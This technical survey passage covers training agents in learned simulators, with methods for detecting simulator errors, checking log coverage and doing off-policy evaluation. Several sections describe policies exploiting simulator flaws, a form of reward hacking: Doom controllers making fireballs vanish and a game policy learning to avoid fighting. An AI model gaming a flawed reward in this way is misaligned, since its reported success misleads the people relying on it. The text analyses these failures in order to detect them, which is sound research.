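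Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured this bias in a learned simulator of a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map. Kieto trained policies in the simulator, picked the promising ones by their results in a fixed set of real games, and then tested them in new real games that had not been used to choose any policy. One policy that looked best in the first set won 45% of those games but 34% of the new ones. The first set had only 60 games for each side of the map, which gives a standard error of about six percentage points. A later policy, chosen on 300 games, won 74% of those and 70% of the new ones.

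Kieto's bias came from luck in real games, so playing more games reduces it. Running more rollouts in a simulator also reduces the effect of luck, but it does not reduce the simulator's errors, because every rollout contains them.

Training is a much more powerful search than choosing among 100 finished policies. The simulator makes mostly the same errors on similar policies, so a million training steps are not a million independent draws. But each step moves the policy in whatever direction raised the simulated reward, even if the increase came from a simulator error. For this reason, *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies and still be unsafe for optimising them.

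*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the problem into a definition. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$V^{\pi}>V^{\pi'}\quad\text{but}\quad \hat V^{\pi'}>\hat V^{\pi}.$$

The paper proves that if the agent can choose any policy, including ones that change their behaviour over time, every simulator is exploitable unless the policies rank in exactly the same order in the simulator as in reality, or all have the same value in one of the two. Exploitation is also essentially unavoidable with smaller sets of policies, as long as they still let a policy's probabilities vary continuously.

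The proof guarantees only that a wrongly ordered pair of policies exists. The two policies may differ by a negligible amount, and training may never come across them. For a relaxed version of the definition, the same paper derives a planning horizon within which exploitation cannot occur. Dann and colleagues make a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning will inevitably find and exploit a simulator's tiniest inaccuracies. Their remedy does not depend on that claim. It fits the simulator against a policy chosen to expose the simulator's largest error in value.

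### The Doom experiment

The best-known case of simulator exploitation is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The task was a version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games is above 750.

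The researchers recorded 10,000 games played by a policy that acted at random. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The second network outputs a probability distribution, so the simulator samples from it at every step. An evolutionary search then tuned a very small controller, with 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible inside the simulator. Finally, the researchers ran the controller in the real game.

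In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. No movement has this effect in the real game. The controller also received the second network's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

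They made such tricks harder by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the samples are. For each temperature they trained a controller in the simulator and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
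| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored almost perfectly in the simulator but slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 0.10, the controller did little to cause this gap. The simulator always sampled the most likely continuation, in which no monster fires, whatever the controller did. Nearly every policy therefore survived to the end, and the search could not tell good policies from bad ones. The vanishing fireballs are a different failure, because in that case the simulator did produce fireballs and the controller learned to make them disappear.

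The simulated scores fall steadily down the table, while the real scores rise and then fall. A team that saw only the simulated scores would have chosen a temperature of 0.10. Ha and Schmidhuber needed real games to find that 1.15 worked best. The controller trained at that temperature beat the previous best published score of 820.

The networks were small by current standards, and the log came from a player that survived 210 steps on average, so it contained few long games. But a larger simulator fitted to better data can still fail in this way, as Kieto's did. It predicted the right number of falling towers, the structures that each team defends, on its training recordings, but 1.79 times as many as really fell in the final policy's own games. Two training runs repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 real games and then dropped to between zero and eight within four to six updates, while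 results in the simulator improved steadily. The policy was learning to stop fighting, because the simulator gave too much experience, the points that heroes collect, for safe play and the reward included a penalty for dying.

### Lower prediction error does not always give better control

Making the simulator more accurate helps less reliably than one might expect, because its builders fit it to predict next states and then use it to find actions with high reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

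The study used two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a simulated half-cheetah run. It used the learned simulators for planning rather than for training a policy. At every step, a search procedure looked for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. The study collected 1,000 simulators for the first task and 2,400 for the second. For each one, it measured the planner's reward in the task, averaged over ten runs, and the likelihood, which is how probable the simulator made the recorded next states. It measured likelihood on three kinds of data: recordings of expert performance, recordings made while the planner was learning, and points spread over the whole range of states and actions.

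Simulators that assigned higher likelihood to the expert recordings tended to lead to more reward, though with a lot of scatter. On the data spread over the whole range, there was no clear relationship between likelihood and reward. So accuracy mattered mostly in the situations that a good controller meets. In the pole task, the researchers also tracked simulators during training and found that reward peaked at a very different point from where validation error was lowest.

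The researchers then searched for changes to one simulator's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the planner's reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. The planner's actions looked much the same before and after, except at one moment when a small change in the simulator's predictions changed the outcome. Ordinary fitting wouldn't look for such a change, so the experiment doesn't show how often one arises by accident. But it shows that two simulators with nearly the same likelihood can lead to very different control performance. The likelihood measures errors across all the recorded data, while errors hurt a planner's performance mainly when they change which action looks best.

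Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained policies inside several versions of a published simulator of a four-legged robot and tested them in a separate physics model. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the simulator on data from that physics model. All 18 predicted the physics better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Singh also trained simulators from scratch, and all of their policies fell over or stood still, even though one of these simulators was more accurate than the original one step ahead. The study covers one robot on flat ground, in a physics model that Singh built by hand, and its planned tests of which measurement best predicts walking were inconclusive.

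*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many ways researchers have proposed to align the two objectives. Lambert and colleagues themselves proposed giving more weight to data near the best trajectory when fitting the simulator. This helped with small datasets, but it requires knowing the best trajectory beforehand.

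### Errors that the agent learns to avoid

Errors can also teach the agent to avoid actions that would work on the real site. Suppose the shop's simulator wrongly shows an out-of-stock warning whenever the agent types a quantity. In training, the agent would learn to buy three items by pressing "Add to cart" three times instead. On the real site the orders would go through, and the agent's real return would almost exactly match its simulated return.

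This match would be no evidence that the simulator is accurate, because errors at state-action pairs that the policy never visits do not affect its simulated value. The simulator could be wrong about every quantity edit, and a builder who took the agent's success as proof of accuracy would find out only after using the simulator for another agent, or for a customer who wants to cut an order from five lamps to two. The agent also never learns the quicker method, and comparing simulated and real return will not reveal this. Some training methods deliberately encourage avoidance by reducing the reward wherever the simulator's predictions are uncertain.

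Kieto's final policy may be an example. It won 421 of 600 real games (70%) when it played one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but neither did the game's built-in opponent when it played itself. The simulator had been much improved by then, but it still produced only 17% as many stuns (attacks that briefly disable an enemy) as the real game, and it placed almost none of them correctly. The policy used stuns before 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for the built-in opponent, and its healing spell reached 0.13 teammates per cast, compared with 0.83. It won by attacking towers all over the map, and the simulator represented towers fairly well.

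Kieto concludes that a policy's skill is limited by the simulator's accuracy on each part of the game, but calls this an inference. A proper test would be to improve how the simulator models stuns and see whether the policy starts using them. Some evidence does not fit the conclusion, because a policy from before the improvements already played in the same style.

### Where training in a simulator has worked

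Policies trained in a learned simulator do not always exploit its errors. The strongest evidence from actual use is a study by the company comma.ai. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) built a learned simulator from 400,000 one-minute recordings of human driving and trained a policy in it to steer a car. They compared this policy with one that learned only by imitating the recordings and another trained in a simulator that redraws recorded images from a shifted viewpoint.

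| Test | Imitation only | Redrawn images | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a normal lane position | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Error against held-out human driving | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The first two tests ran in a hand-built driving simulator, where each policy's steering affected the situations it faced next. The policy that best matched held-out recordings performed worst there. The company then put the two simulator-trained policies into its driver-assistance system. Over about two months, among 500 users, drivers kept the policy from the learned simulator switched on for 52% of the distance they drove, compared with 48% for the other. These figures from real roads measure how willing drivers were to leave the system on, not how often it made mistakes. The policies controlled only the steering,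 while a conventional controller handled the speed.

The training method left less room for exploitation than ordinary reinforcement learning does, because the policy was not maximising a reward that simulator errors could inflate. Instead, it learned to copy the actions of a companion model, which was given the human driver's position a few seconds later in the recording and worked out a route back to it. The policy still exploited visual flaws in the redrawn images. These flaws depended on how far the car had drifted from the recorded path, so the policy could use them to predict the right action. Goff and colleagues responded by adding noise that limited the visual information reaching the policy to about 700 bits.

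In software, the most direct evidence is the Qwen Team's search agent, which trained on simulated searches and outscored an agent trained with a live search engine. Exploitation of the simulator's errors evidently did not ruin the agent, but the simulated searches were deliberately awkward, so the comparison does not isolate the simulator's accuracy. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and suggests that this is because its method predicts only a short way ahead and plans again after every step.

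In most of these successes, something kept the policy close to reality. Goff and colleagues had human driving to copy, and Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, was penalized for straying from recorded play. Ha and Schmidhuber chose their temperature by playing the real game. Kieto's policy stopped collapsing after Kieto dropped the penalty for dying and kept the policy close to the version that had done best in real games. Without such a restraint, a high simulated return is much weaker evidence that a policy will work in the real environment.

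### Signs to watch for during training

The most informative sign is a simulated return that rises while the real return stalls or falls. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply a standard measure from robotics to agents built on large general-purpose models:

$$G(\pi)=\psi_s(\pi)-\psi_r(\pi),$$

where $\psi_s$ and $\psi_r$ are the same score measured in the simulator and in the real environment. If the shop's agent goes from 0.60 to 0.80 in the simulator while staying at 0.55 on the real site, $G$ has grown from 0.05 to 0.25. A gap that is large but steady may only mean that the simulator is harder or easier than reality, as it was for the best Doom controller, whose gap was negative. A growing gap suggests that training is finding errors.

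Measuring $G$ requires real runs. Kieto used sixty per check, which is enough to reveal a collapse from 50% to 5% but not a slow loss of five points. Reward, deaths and the randomness of the policy can all be measured in the simulator without real runs. But during a collapse in Kieto's study, no quantity measured there had a correlation with real wins stronger than 0.37 in either direction. Kills and deaths in real games had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. Kieto suggests that scoring a few real games on such behaviour could replace most of the 38,000 used to choose policies.

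Successes that come too easily are another warning sign. The agent may reach the confirmation page in two steps where the earlier agent took nine, or the same short sequence of clicks may succeed on very different tasks. Never failing in the simulator is just as suspicious. The Doom controllers with the worst real scores survived to the end of nearly every simulated game. The recording that Singh used contains no falls, so a simulator fitted only to that recording has no falls to learn from. But exploitation doesn't always look quick or easy. In Kieto's collapses, the real games grew longer until they hit the time limit.

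Some errors break a rule that a program can check, such as a subtotal that differs from the sum of its lines. Singh tried a similar check on the robot, testing whether the predicted joint angles changed at the predicted joint speeds. The check helped rank some groups of simulators but did not work as an alarm while a simulator was running.

The builders can compare how often the agent takes each action on each kind of page with how often the earlier agent did in the log. If quantity edits rise from 1% of steps to 80% during training, the agent has found either a real shortcut or an error in the simulator, and the simulated return will look the same in both cases. The comparison needs only the log and the simulated rollouts, so running it after every round of training takes almost no compute.

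## Checking which actions the log covers

The cheapest check on a simulator needs no new interaction with the real environment. It needs only the log, the simulator, and some rollouts of the new agent inside the simulator to show roughly which actions the agent will take. The builders then work through five steps:

1. Find out who or what chose the logged actions.
2. Count how often each type of action occurs and how often it led to each result.
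3. Measure held-out accuracy separately for each of these groups, which statisticians call strata.
4. Check whether the log contains the agent's combinations of state and action.
5. Check whether the simulator's predictions depend on the action at all.

### Who acted and what happened

The builders first need to ask whether the logged actor was a customer, a script or an earlier agent, what task it had, and whether it could see anything the simulator does not receive. They also need to know which steps somebody filtered out of the log.

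Counting comes next. Suppose the shop's log has 100,000 steps, again with only two actions, and the builders hold out 10,000 of the steps.

| Action | Result on the real site | Steps in the log | Steps held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to cart | Item added | 98,000 | 9,800 |
| Add to cart | Out-of-stock warning | 1,000 | 100 |
| Type a quantity | Quantity and price change | 940 | 94 |
| Type a quantity | Product removed | 58 | 6 |
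| Type a quantity | Stock warning | 2 | 0 |

Splitting the action counts by result shows that only two of the 1,000 quantity edits produced a stock warning, and neither is in the held-out set. The total alone would make coverage look adequate.

Small groups also give weak evidence when the simulator gets everything right. If it makes no mistakes on $n$ independent examples, its true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

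$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

This limit is about 3% for the 94 ordinary quantity edits and 39% for the six removals. Edits from the same session resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number from separate sessions.

### Accuracy for each kind of transition

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single average can hide. The researchers ran an agent based on GPT-4o-mini in 191 small tool environments, such as a mutual fund manager and a phone login system. Each is a Python program whose tools read or change stored records. At every step they saved the tool call, its reply, and the complete stored state before and after. They selected 400 of these transitions from 167 environments, sorted by whether the call succeeded and how many fields it changed. They got every correct answer by running the real code, so they didn't need one model to judge another.

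The simulators were seven general-purpose language models. Each received the full state before the call, the call and the tool's source code, and had to produce the tool's reply and a list of changes to the state. The table shows how often the resulting state was exactly right.

| Model | Nothing changes (100 transitions) | 1–2 changes (50) | 3–6 changes (200) | 7–12 changes (50) | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
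| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 22% | 8.5% | 4% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 46% | 17% | 24% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 40% | 17.5% | 26% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 48% | 17.5% | 18% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 40% | 12% | 16% | 37.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 50% | 16% | 22% | 41.8% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 44% | 14% | 28% | 41.0% |

The first column combines failed calls with calls that only read data. Every model scored at least 97% on each smaller group within that column. On calls that changed three or more fields, every model was right less than a third of the time.

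The last column depends on the mix that Liu and colleagues chose, in which a quarter of the transitions change nothing. GPT-5.4 got 22.7% of the state-changing transitions right. If a share $w$ of the steps in a log changes nothing, its expected score is

$$w\times100\%+(1-w)\times22.7\%.$$

This gives 42% for the benchmark's mix, 61% for a log that is half reads, and 92% for a log that is 90% searches and lookups. A team with the third log would report 92% accuracy for a model that gets more than three quarters of writes wrong. Accuracy also depends on the kind of write. GPT-5.4 got 60% of single-field changes right and 2% of five-field changes.

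Some of this drop comes from the scoring. In one login call, the program writes the current time into one of five fields, and no model could know that time from its input. Such values appear in 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes. A team that copies the test should blank out timestamps and random identifiers before comparing. The number of changes is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Six models correctly predicted a call that blocked ten consecutive dates in a calendar, because all ten changes followed one pattern.

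The groups in the table are small, with only four to six transitions at some change counts. A second set, with 100 transitions at each count, showed the same broad decline. Across the seven models, the predicted state was correct for 53% to 81% of single-field changes, 22% to 39% of two-field changes and 1% to 6% of five-field changes. Letting the models reason at length before answering made little difference on the original set. Newer models may do better, but a builder would need separate figures for reads and writes to find out.

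Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a much smaller model. A version trained only on transitions that changed something had the highest overall state accuracy of any model in the study, 47.5%. But it never produced the right reply when a call failed or changed nothing, because its training data contained no such replies. An agent using it as a simulator would get success messages after failed actions. Cleaning a log by removing the steps where nothing happened risks the same outcome.

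The builders also need to check replies and states separately. For four of the seven models, between 50% and 64% of the wrong states after three or more changes came with exactly the right reply. In the shop, this would be a page that shows "Quantity updated" while the simulated cart keeps the old number, and the agent would see nothing wrong until checkout. If the builders have access to the site's database, they can compare its records with the simulated state. Otherwise, they can run the simulator on its own predictions for several steps of a logged session and compare later pages, such as the order summary, with the logged ones.

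Actions on a website fall naturally into searching and reading, adding, editing, deleting, and submitting, with a separate group for failed actions of each type. The builders can estimate how much each step changed by comparing the pages before and after it, without labelling the steps by hand.

A single accuracy figure can also depend on which steps it includes. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, training a model as a simulator raised the accuracy of its predictions during command-line tasks from 69.9% to 78.3%. Both figures include only turns in which the model's reasoning contained an explicit prediction. If training also changed which commands the model made predictions about, the two percentages cover different mixes of commands.

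### Familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations

Strata defined by action type miss gaps that depend on the state. For example, the log may contain many presses of "Back" but none on a product page. Nam and colleagues built AnyGoal to test this kind of gap in control tasks. They gave four standard tasks new goals, making eight variants in which the agent needs familiar movements in situations where the expert never made them. One variant is Avoid-T, and another requires pulling a peg out of a slot where the expert always inserted it.

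They first had to show that nothing in the new tasks was strange on its own. For each variable, such as the position of the hand or the angle of the block, they compared the new data with the training data in three ways:

- **Range.** At least 99% of the new values must lie between the smallest and largest training values.
- **Mahalanobis distance.** This measures how far a point $x$ lies from the training average $\mu$, relative to the spread of the training data, which the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes: $d^2(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$. At least 95% of the new points must be closer than the 99th percentile of the training points.
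- **Density.** A smoothed histogram estimates how crowded the training data is around each point. At least 95% of the new points must lie in places at least as crowded as the 1st percentile of the training points.

The three checks catch different problems. Only the density check would detect a value that is inside the range but in an empty gap between two clusters. Angles have no natural minimum or maximum, so Nam and colleagues skipped the range check for some of them. All eight variants passed every remaining check.

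They then joined the action, the agent's state and the positions of the objects at each step into one vector, and estimated the density of these vectors in the training data. The joint score is the share of new vectors whose density is above the 1st percentile for the training data. A task can pass all the separate checks and still have a low joint score, which means its combinations are rare even though each part is common.

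Most variables in a web or tool log are categories, so counts can replace densities. The builders sort every step into a cell by page type and action type, and write $n(s,a)$ for the number of logged steps in the cell that contains $(s,a)$. If the new agent takes $m$ steps $(s_j,a_j)$ in its rollouts, the uncovered share is

$$U_k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[n(s_j,a_j)<k\right],$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of examples that the builders are willing to rely on. With $k=30$, a $U_k$ of 0.40 means that 40% of the agent's steps fall into cells with fewer than 30 logged examples. The list of those cells, sorted by how often the agent uses them, is more useful than the number itself because it tells the builders which data to collect first.

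Finer cells show more accurately which actions the log covers, but their number grows quickly. Twenty page types and fifteen action types make 300 cells. Adding whether the customer is logged in and whether the cart is empty makes 1,200, and many of those will have no examples even in a large log. It makes sense to start with page and action, then split a cell further only where a programmer who knows the site expects the action to work differently depending on such details.

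### Whether the simulator responds to the action

To find out whether a simulator ignores the action, Nam and colleagues keep the state fixed and change the action. Their action-sensitivity score is

$$S_\theta(s)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{cf}}|}\sum_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{cf}}}\left\|\phi_\theta(s,a)-\phi_\theta(s,a')\right\|_2.$$

Here $a$ is the action in the log, $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{cf}}$ is a fixed set of alternative actions, and $\phi_\theta(s,a)$ is the simulator's internal representation after it receives the state and an action. The double bars denote the distance between two representations. If the simulator ignores the action, every distance is zero.

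For tasks where the agent moves on a flat surface, the set contains nine actions, eight in different directions plus standing still, all of a size that occurs in the log. For a robot arm that takes five motor commands, evenly spaced commands would not produce evenly spaced movements, so Nam and colleagues tried commands from the recordings and kept nine that moved the hand to well-separated places.

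In all four tasks, the sensitivity score was lower where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. For example, a simulator trained on a task with two connected rooms responded less to changes of action in places where the expert reliably headed for the doorway. Low sensitivity shows where to look for errors but doesn't prove there is one, since some actions really have no effect in some states.

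To run the test on a web simulator, the builders take a few hundred logged pages. For each one, they keep the history the same and have the simulator predict the next page after the logged action and after several other actions that the page allows. They then compare the predicted pages field by field. A language model may produce slightly different pages for the same action, so they should also run the logged action twice and use the difference between those two predictions as a baseline. If "Back", "Remove" and "Add to cart" all lead to a cart with the new item in it, the simulator is predicting the result of what the earlier agent usually did.

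A quicker check reuses the held-out test. The builders replace each logged action with one that should have a different result, then measure how often the simulator still predicts the recorded next page. A simulator that has learned the effects of actions should almost never predict that page. If the prediction still matches on 60% of product pages, the simulator is ignoring the action on many of them.

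### How much a missing combination matters

A simulator can predict well even for an empty cell. Nam and colleagues tested five simulators that work from images and three that receive the true positions of everything, so they don't have to interpret a picture. The table shows one of those three. The error ratio compares its prediction error on the new task with its error on the original one, and the success rates are for a planner that chooses actions using the simulator.

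| New task | Must handle an object | Error ratio | Planning success, original task | Planning success, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a triangular route between points | No | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Avoid the T-shaped block | No | 1.2 | 92.7% | 100% |
| Move around the box without touching the peg | No | 1.5 | 74.0% | 92.0% |
| Move the gripper between points near a cube | No | 14 | 30.0% | 95.3% |
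| Place the block across its target as a plus sign | Yes | 476 | 92.7% | 70.7% |
| Push the block away from its usual target | Yes | 52 | 92.7% | 81.3% |
| Pull the peg out of the box | Yes | 54 | 74.0% | 16.7% |
| Grip the cube by opposite edges | Yes | 940 | 30.0% | 18.7% |

Across the three true-state simulators and the four tasks that involve handling an object, the error grew by a factor of 13 to about 1,000 in ten of the twelve cases. In the tasks with free movement, it mostly stayed close to the original or fell, except with the cube for two of the simulators. The largest ratios are partly due to tiny errors on the original tasks, but the planner's success rates also fell in all four object-handling tasks.

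Nam and colleagues explain that moving left has much the same effect everywhere in empty space, so a simulator can learn it in one place and reuse it in another. The effect of a push depends on exactly where the hand touches the block and how the block is turned. Actions on a website probably differ in the same way, although AnyGoal did not test a web simulator. A link to the help page works the same way from every page, so a cell with few examples of it is a small risk. The effect of a discount code depends on what is in the cart, which account is logged in and which other codes are active. The builders should worry first about empty cells for actions like the discount code.

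Lower prediction error did not reliably go with better planning, as in the pole and half-cheetah tasks of Lambert and colleagues. On the triangular route, one of the image-based simulators had its error fall to about 1% of the original, yet planning success fell from 90% to 73%. On the task of avoiding the block, another simulator's error rose to only 1.4 times the original, and planning success fell from 85% to 27%.

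Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, looked for the same link within single tasks. They tested the block-pushing task Push-T in four settings, each further from the training data than the one before: expert recordings from training, held-out expert recordings, recordings of random movement, and random movement with the colours, shapes and sizes changed. For each setting, they ran 256 trajectories and compared the simulator's prediction error on successful and failed plans. Error rose as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both simulators tested.

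A shop that used a limit on prediction error to filter out bad simulated sessions would therefore discard many good ones and keep many bad ones. Maes and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that plans fail more because of unfamiliar inputs than because of the size of the error. The overlap is consistent with that view but does not establish it, because the kind of error could matter more than its total size.

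Their tests of appearance support checking unfamiliar states separately. Changing only the agent's colour cut one simulator's planning success from 50.8% to 12%, and changing the background colour cut it to 6%, although the physics stayed the same. For a text simulator, the corresponding change might be a new page layout or a shop in another language, so the builders should count page versions and languages in the log as well as actions.

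### Novelty detection while the agent runs

The counts describe the log as a whole, but a policy changes during training and can reach unfamiliar states between checks. A novelty detector scores every step as it happens. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained a second network, a variational autoencoder, on the same images as their simulator. It compresses each state and then tries to rebuild it. The rebuilding error is larger for unfamiliar states, so it serves as a novelty score.

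Their planner adds this score to its cost. For a planned sequence of actions, the cost is

$$L=L_g+w\sum_i L_r^{z_i},$$

where $L_g$ is the distance between the final predicted state and the goal, $L_r^{z_i}$ is the rebuilding error of the $i$-th predicted state, and $w$ sets how strongly to avoid the unfamiliar. They tested it on simulated robot tasks with small training sets: pushing grains, pushing a rope and moving a cloth. The final distance from the goal fell from 0.391 to 0.362 for the grains, from 1.394 to 1.014 for the rope and from 9.228 to 5.372 for the cloth.

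These results are encouraging but limited, because each average covers only five scenes and each figure is the best of the four weights the researchers tried for that task. With the grains, the smallest weight did worse than using no detector. Jing and Boularias also acknowledge that the method steers the planner away from every unseen state, including good ones.

Their detector scores only the predicted state. If the agent presses "Back" and the simulator wrongly predicts the usual cart page, the novelty score is low because that page is familiar. A detector for a web or tool simulator should also score the state and action that go into the prediction. The simplest version looks up the cell count $n(s,a)$ at every step and marks the step when the count is below $k$. The builders can then stop the rollout there, leave its reward out of training, or save the step for a test on the real site.

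*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* uses a different kind of flag. It instructs its language-model simulator to write something plausible when the real environment would reveal content the simulator cannot know, and to record that content as uncertain. These notes can catch a made-up product name or file, which counts of actions cannot. But the same model makes the prediction and writes the note, so its confident mistakes go unflagged. Comparing the notes with the counts would show whether the simulator reports uncertainty in the cells where the log has little data.

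### What the log leaves out

All of these checks can use only the information that was recorded. Suppose a shop gives a discount to customers who have been members for a year, but the log does not store the date they joined. Cart pages with and without the discount then land in the same cell, which can hold thousands of examples and still mix two different rules. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes a related problem for large software systems, whose state may not fit into one prompt. The builders must choose an excerpt for the simulator, and it may leave out the file that decides what happens next. A coverage count based on the excerpts would not show this omission.

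Whoever defines the cells also has to guess which differences between actions change how the site responds. If "type a quantity" is one cell, a log full of orders for two or three items appears to cover an order for fifty, although only the larger order might trigger a bulk price.

Predictions can be inaccurate even in a full cell. The seven language models had the complete state and the tool's source code and still got most writes wrong. The builders therefore have to check each cell's accuracy as well as its count. The uncovered share comes from rollouts in the simulator, so the simulator's errors can distort it.

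Cells with no logged steps have no accuracy to report. The sensitivity test can show that the simulator predicts different outcomes for different actions in those cells, but only data from the real site can show which predictions are right.

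## Reweighting logged data toward the agent's own actions

If the log has at least a few examples of an action, the builders can give those examples more weight. In the two-action example, quantity edits make up half of the new agent's steps but only 1% of the log, so the builders can count each logged edit fifty times. This method, called importance weighting, comes from off-policy evaluation, the branch of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of a target policy from data another policy generated.

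### Weighting the held-out errors

The weight of a logged step is the probability that the new agent would take the logged action, divided by the probability that the behaviour policy took it:

$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\beta(a_i\mid s_i)}, \qquad \hat E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\mathbf{1}\left[\hat s'_i\neq s'_i\right].$$

The behaviour policy takes action $a$ with probability $\beta(a\mid s)$, and multiplying this by the weight gives $\pi(a\mid s)$. On average, $\hat E$ therefore equals the simulator's error rate under the new agent's choice of actions.

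In the example, the weights are $0.5/0.99\approx0.505$ for "Add to cart" and $0.5/0.01=50$ for a quantity edit. Suppose the held-out log has 1,000 transitions. The simulator gets ten of the 990 "Add to cart" steps wrong and six of the ten quantity edits, so its plain accuracy is 98.4%. The weighted error is

$$\frac{10\times0.505+6\times50}{1000}\approx0.305,$$

which is the new agent's true error rate.

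Nearly all of this figure comes from ten transitions, and one more or one fewer error among them would move it by five percentage points. The usual measure of the problem is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\rho_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{25{,}250}\approx40.$$

The 1,000 logged transitions are roughly as informative as 40 from the new agent itself. Across many logs of this size, the weighted error would have a standard deviation of about 12 points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ lowers this to about 9 but adds a small bias.

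With only two actions, weighting serves the same purpose as measuring each action's error separately and averaging the results in proportion to how often the new agent takes each. Weighting is more useful when the action probabilities differ from page to page, because there are then too many groups to tabulate.

The weights should average about 1, so their average helps check whether the log covers the new agent's actions. If the log has no quantity edits, every step is an "Add to cart" with a weight of $0.5/1=0.5$. The weighted error is then 0.5%, which looks better than the plain error of 1%. But the average weight is 0.5, because half of the new agent's actions are missing from the log. Dividing by the sum of the weights would hide this, so the builders should check the average weight first.

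A harder limitation is that these weights correct for the choice of action but not for the states in which the agent acts. $\hat E$ describes a new agent that takes over for a single step on pages the earlier agent reached. This makes no difference in the example, because the error rates are the same on every page. On a real site, an agent that edits quantities also reaches different pages, where the error rates may differ.

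### Three ways to estimate a policy's value

Off-policy evaluation usually estimates a policy's value instead of an error rate, and its methods fall into three families. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the formulas for all three.

Importance sampling, which they credit to Precup and colleagues (2000), multiplies the weights along a whole session of $T$ steps. Writing $\rho_{1:t}=\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_t$, the estimate from one logged session is

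$$V_{\text{IS}}=\rho_{1:T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad V_{\text{step-IS}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_{1:t}\,r_t.$$

The step-wise version has less variance because it weights each reward only by the actions that came before it. The final estimate, averaged over sessions, is unbiased (right on average over many possible logs) if the behaviour probabilities are correct and the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action the target policy might take. The method needs no model of the environment.

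The direct method fits a model of the environment and evaluates the target policy inside it. With $M$ rollouts, in which $\pi$ chooses the actions and $\hat P$ the next states, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\hat r_t^{(m)}.$$

Using a learned simulator to score an agent is therefore a direct method. The estimate is unbiased if the simulator's transitions and rewards are correct at the state-action pairs the target policy visits or, more rarely, if its errors in value cancel. The behaviour probabilities do not matter. Jiang and Li note that such estimates have low variance but a bias that is generally hard to measure from the data.

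Doubly robust estimators start from the model's estimate and use the weighted log to correct it. For a task with a single step,

$$V_{\text{DR}}=\hat V(s)+\rho\left(r-\hat R(s,a)\right),$$

where $\hat R(s,a)$ is the model's predicted reward and $\hat V(s)$ is its average over the target policy's actions. The term in brackets is the model's mistake on a logged step. Jiang and Li extended this to sessions by applying it at every step, working backwards from the end:

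$$V_{\text{DR}}^{(t)}=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\left(r_t+\gamma V_{\text{DR}}^{(t+1)}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right).$$

Here $\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the model's estimate of the total reward after taking $a_t$ in $s_t$. The corrected estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the model is right, because the correction removes the model's bias when the weights are right and averages zero when the model is. Even with a perfect model, the weights still multiply the randomness of the environment.

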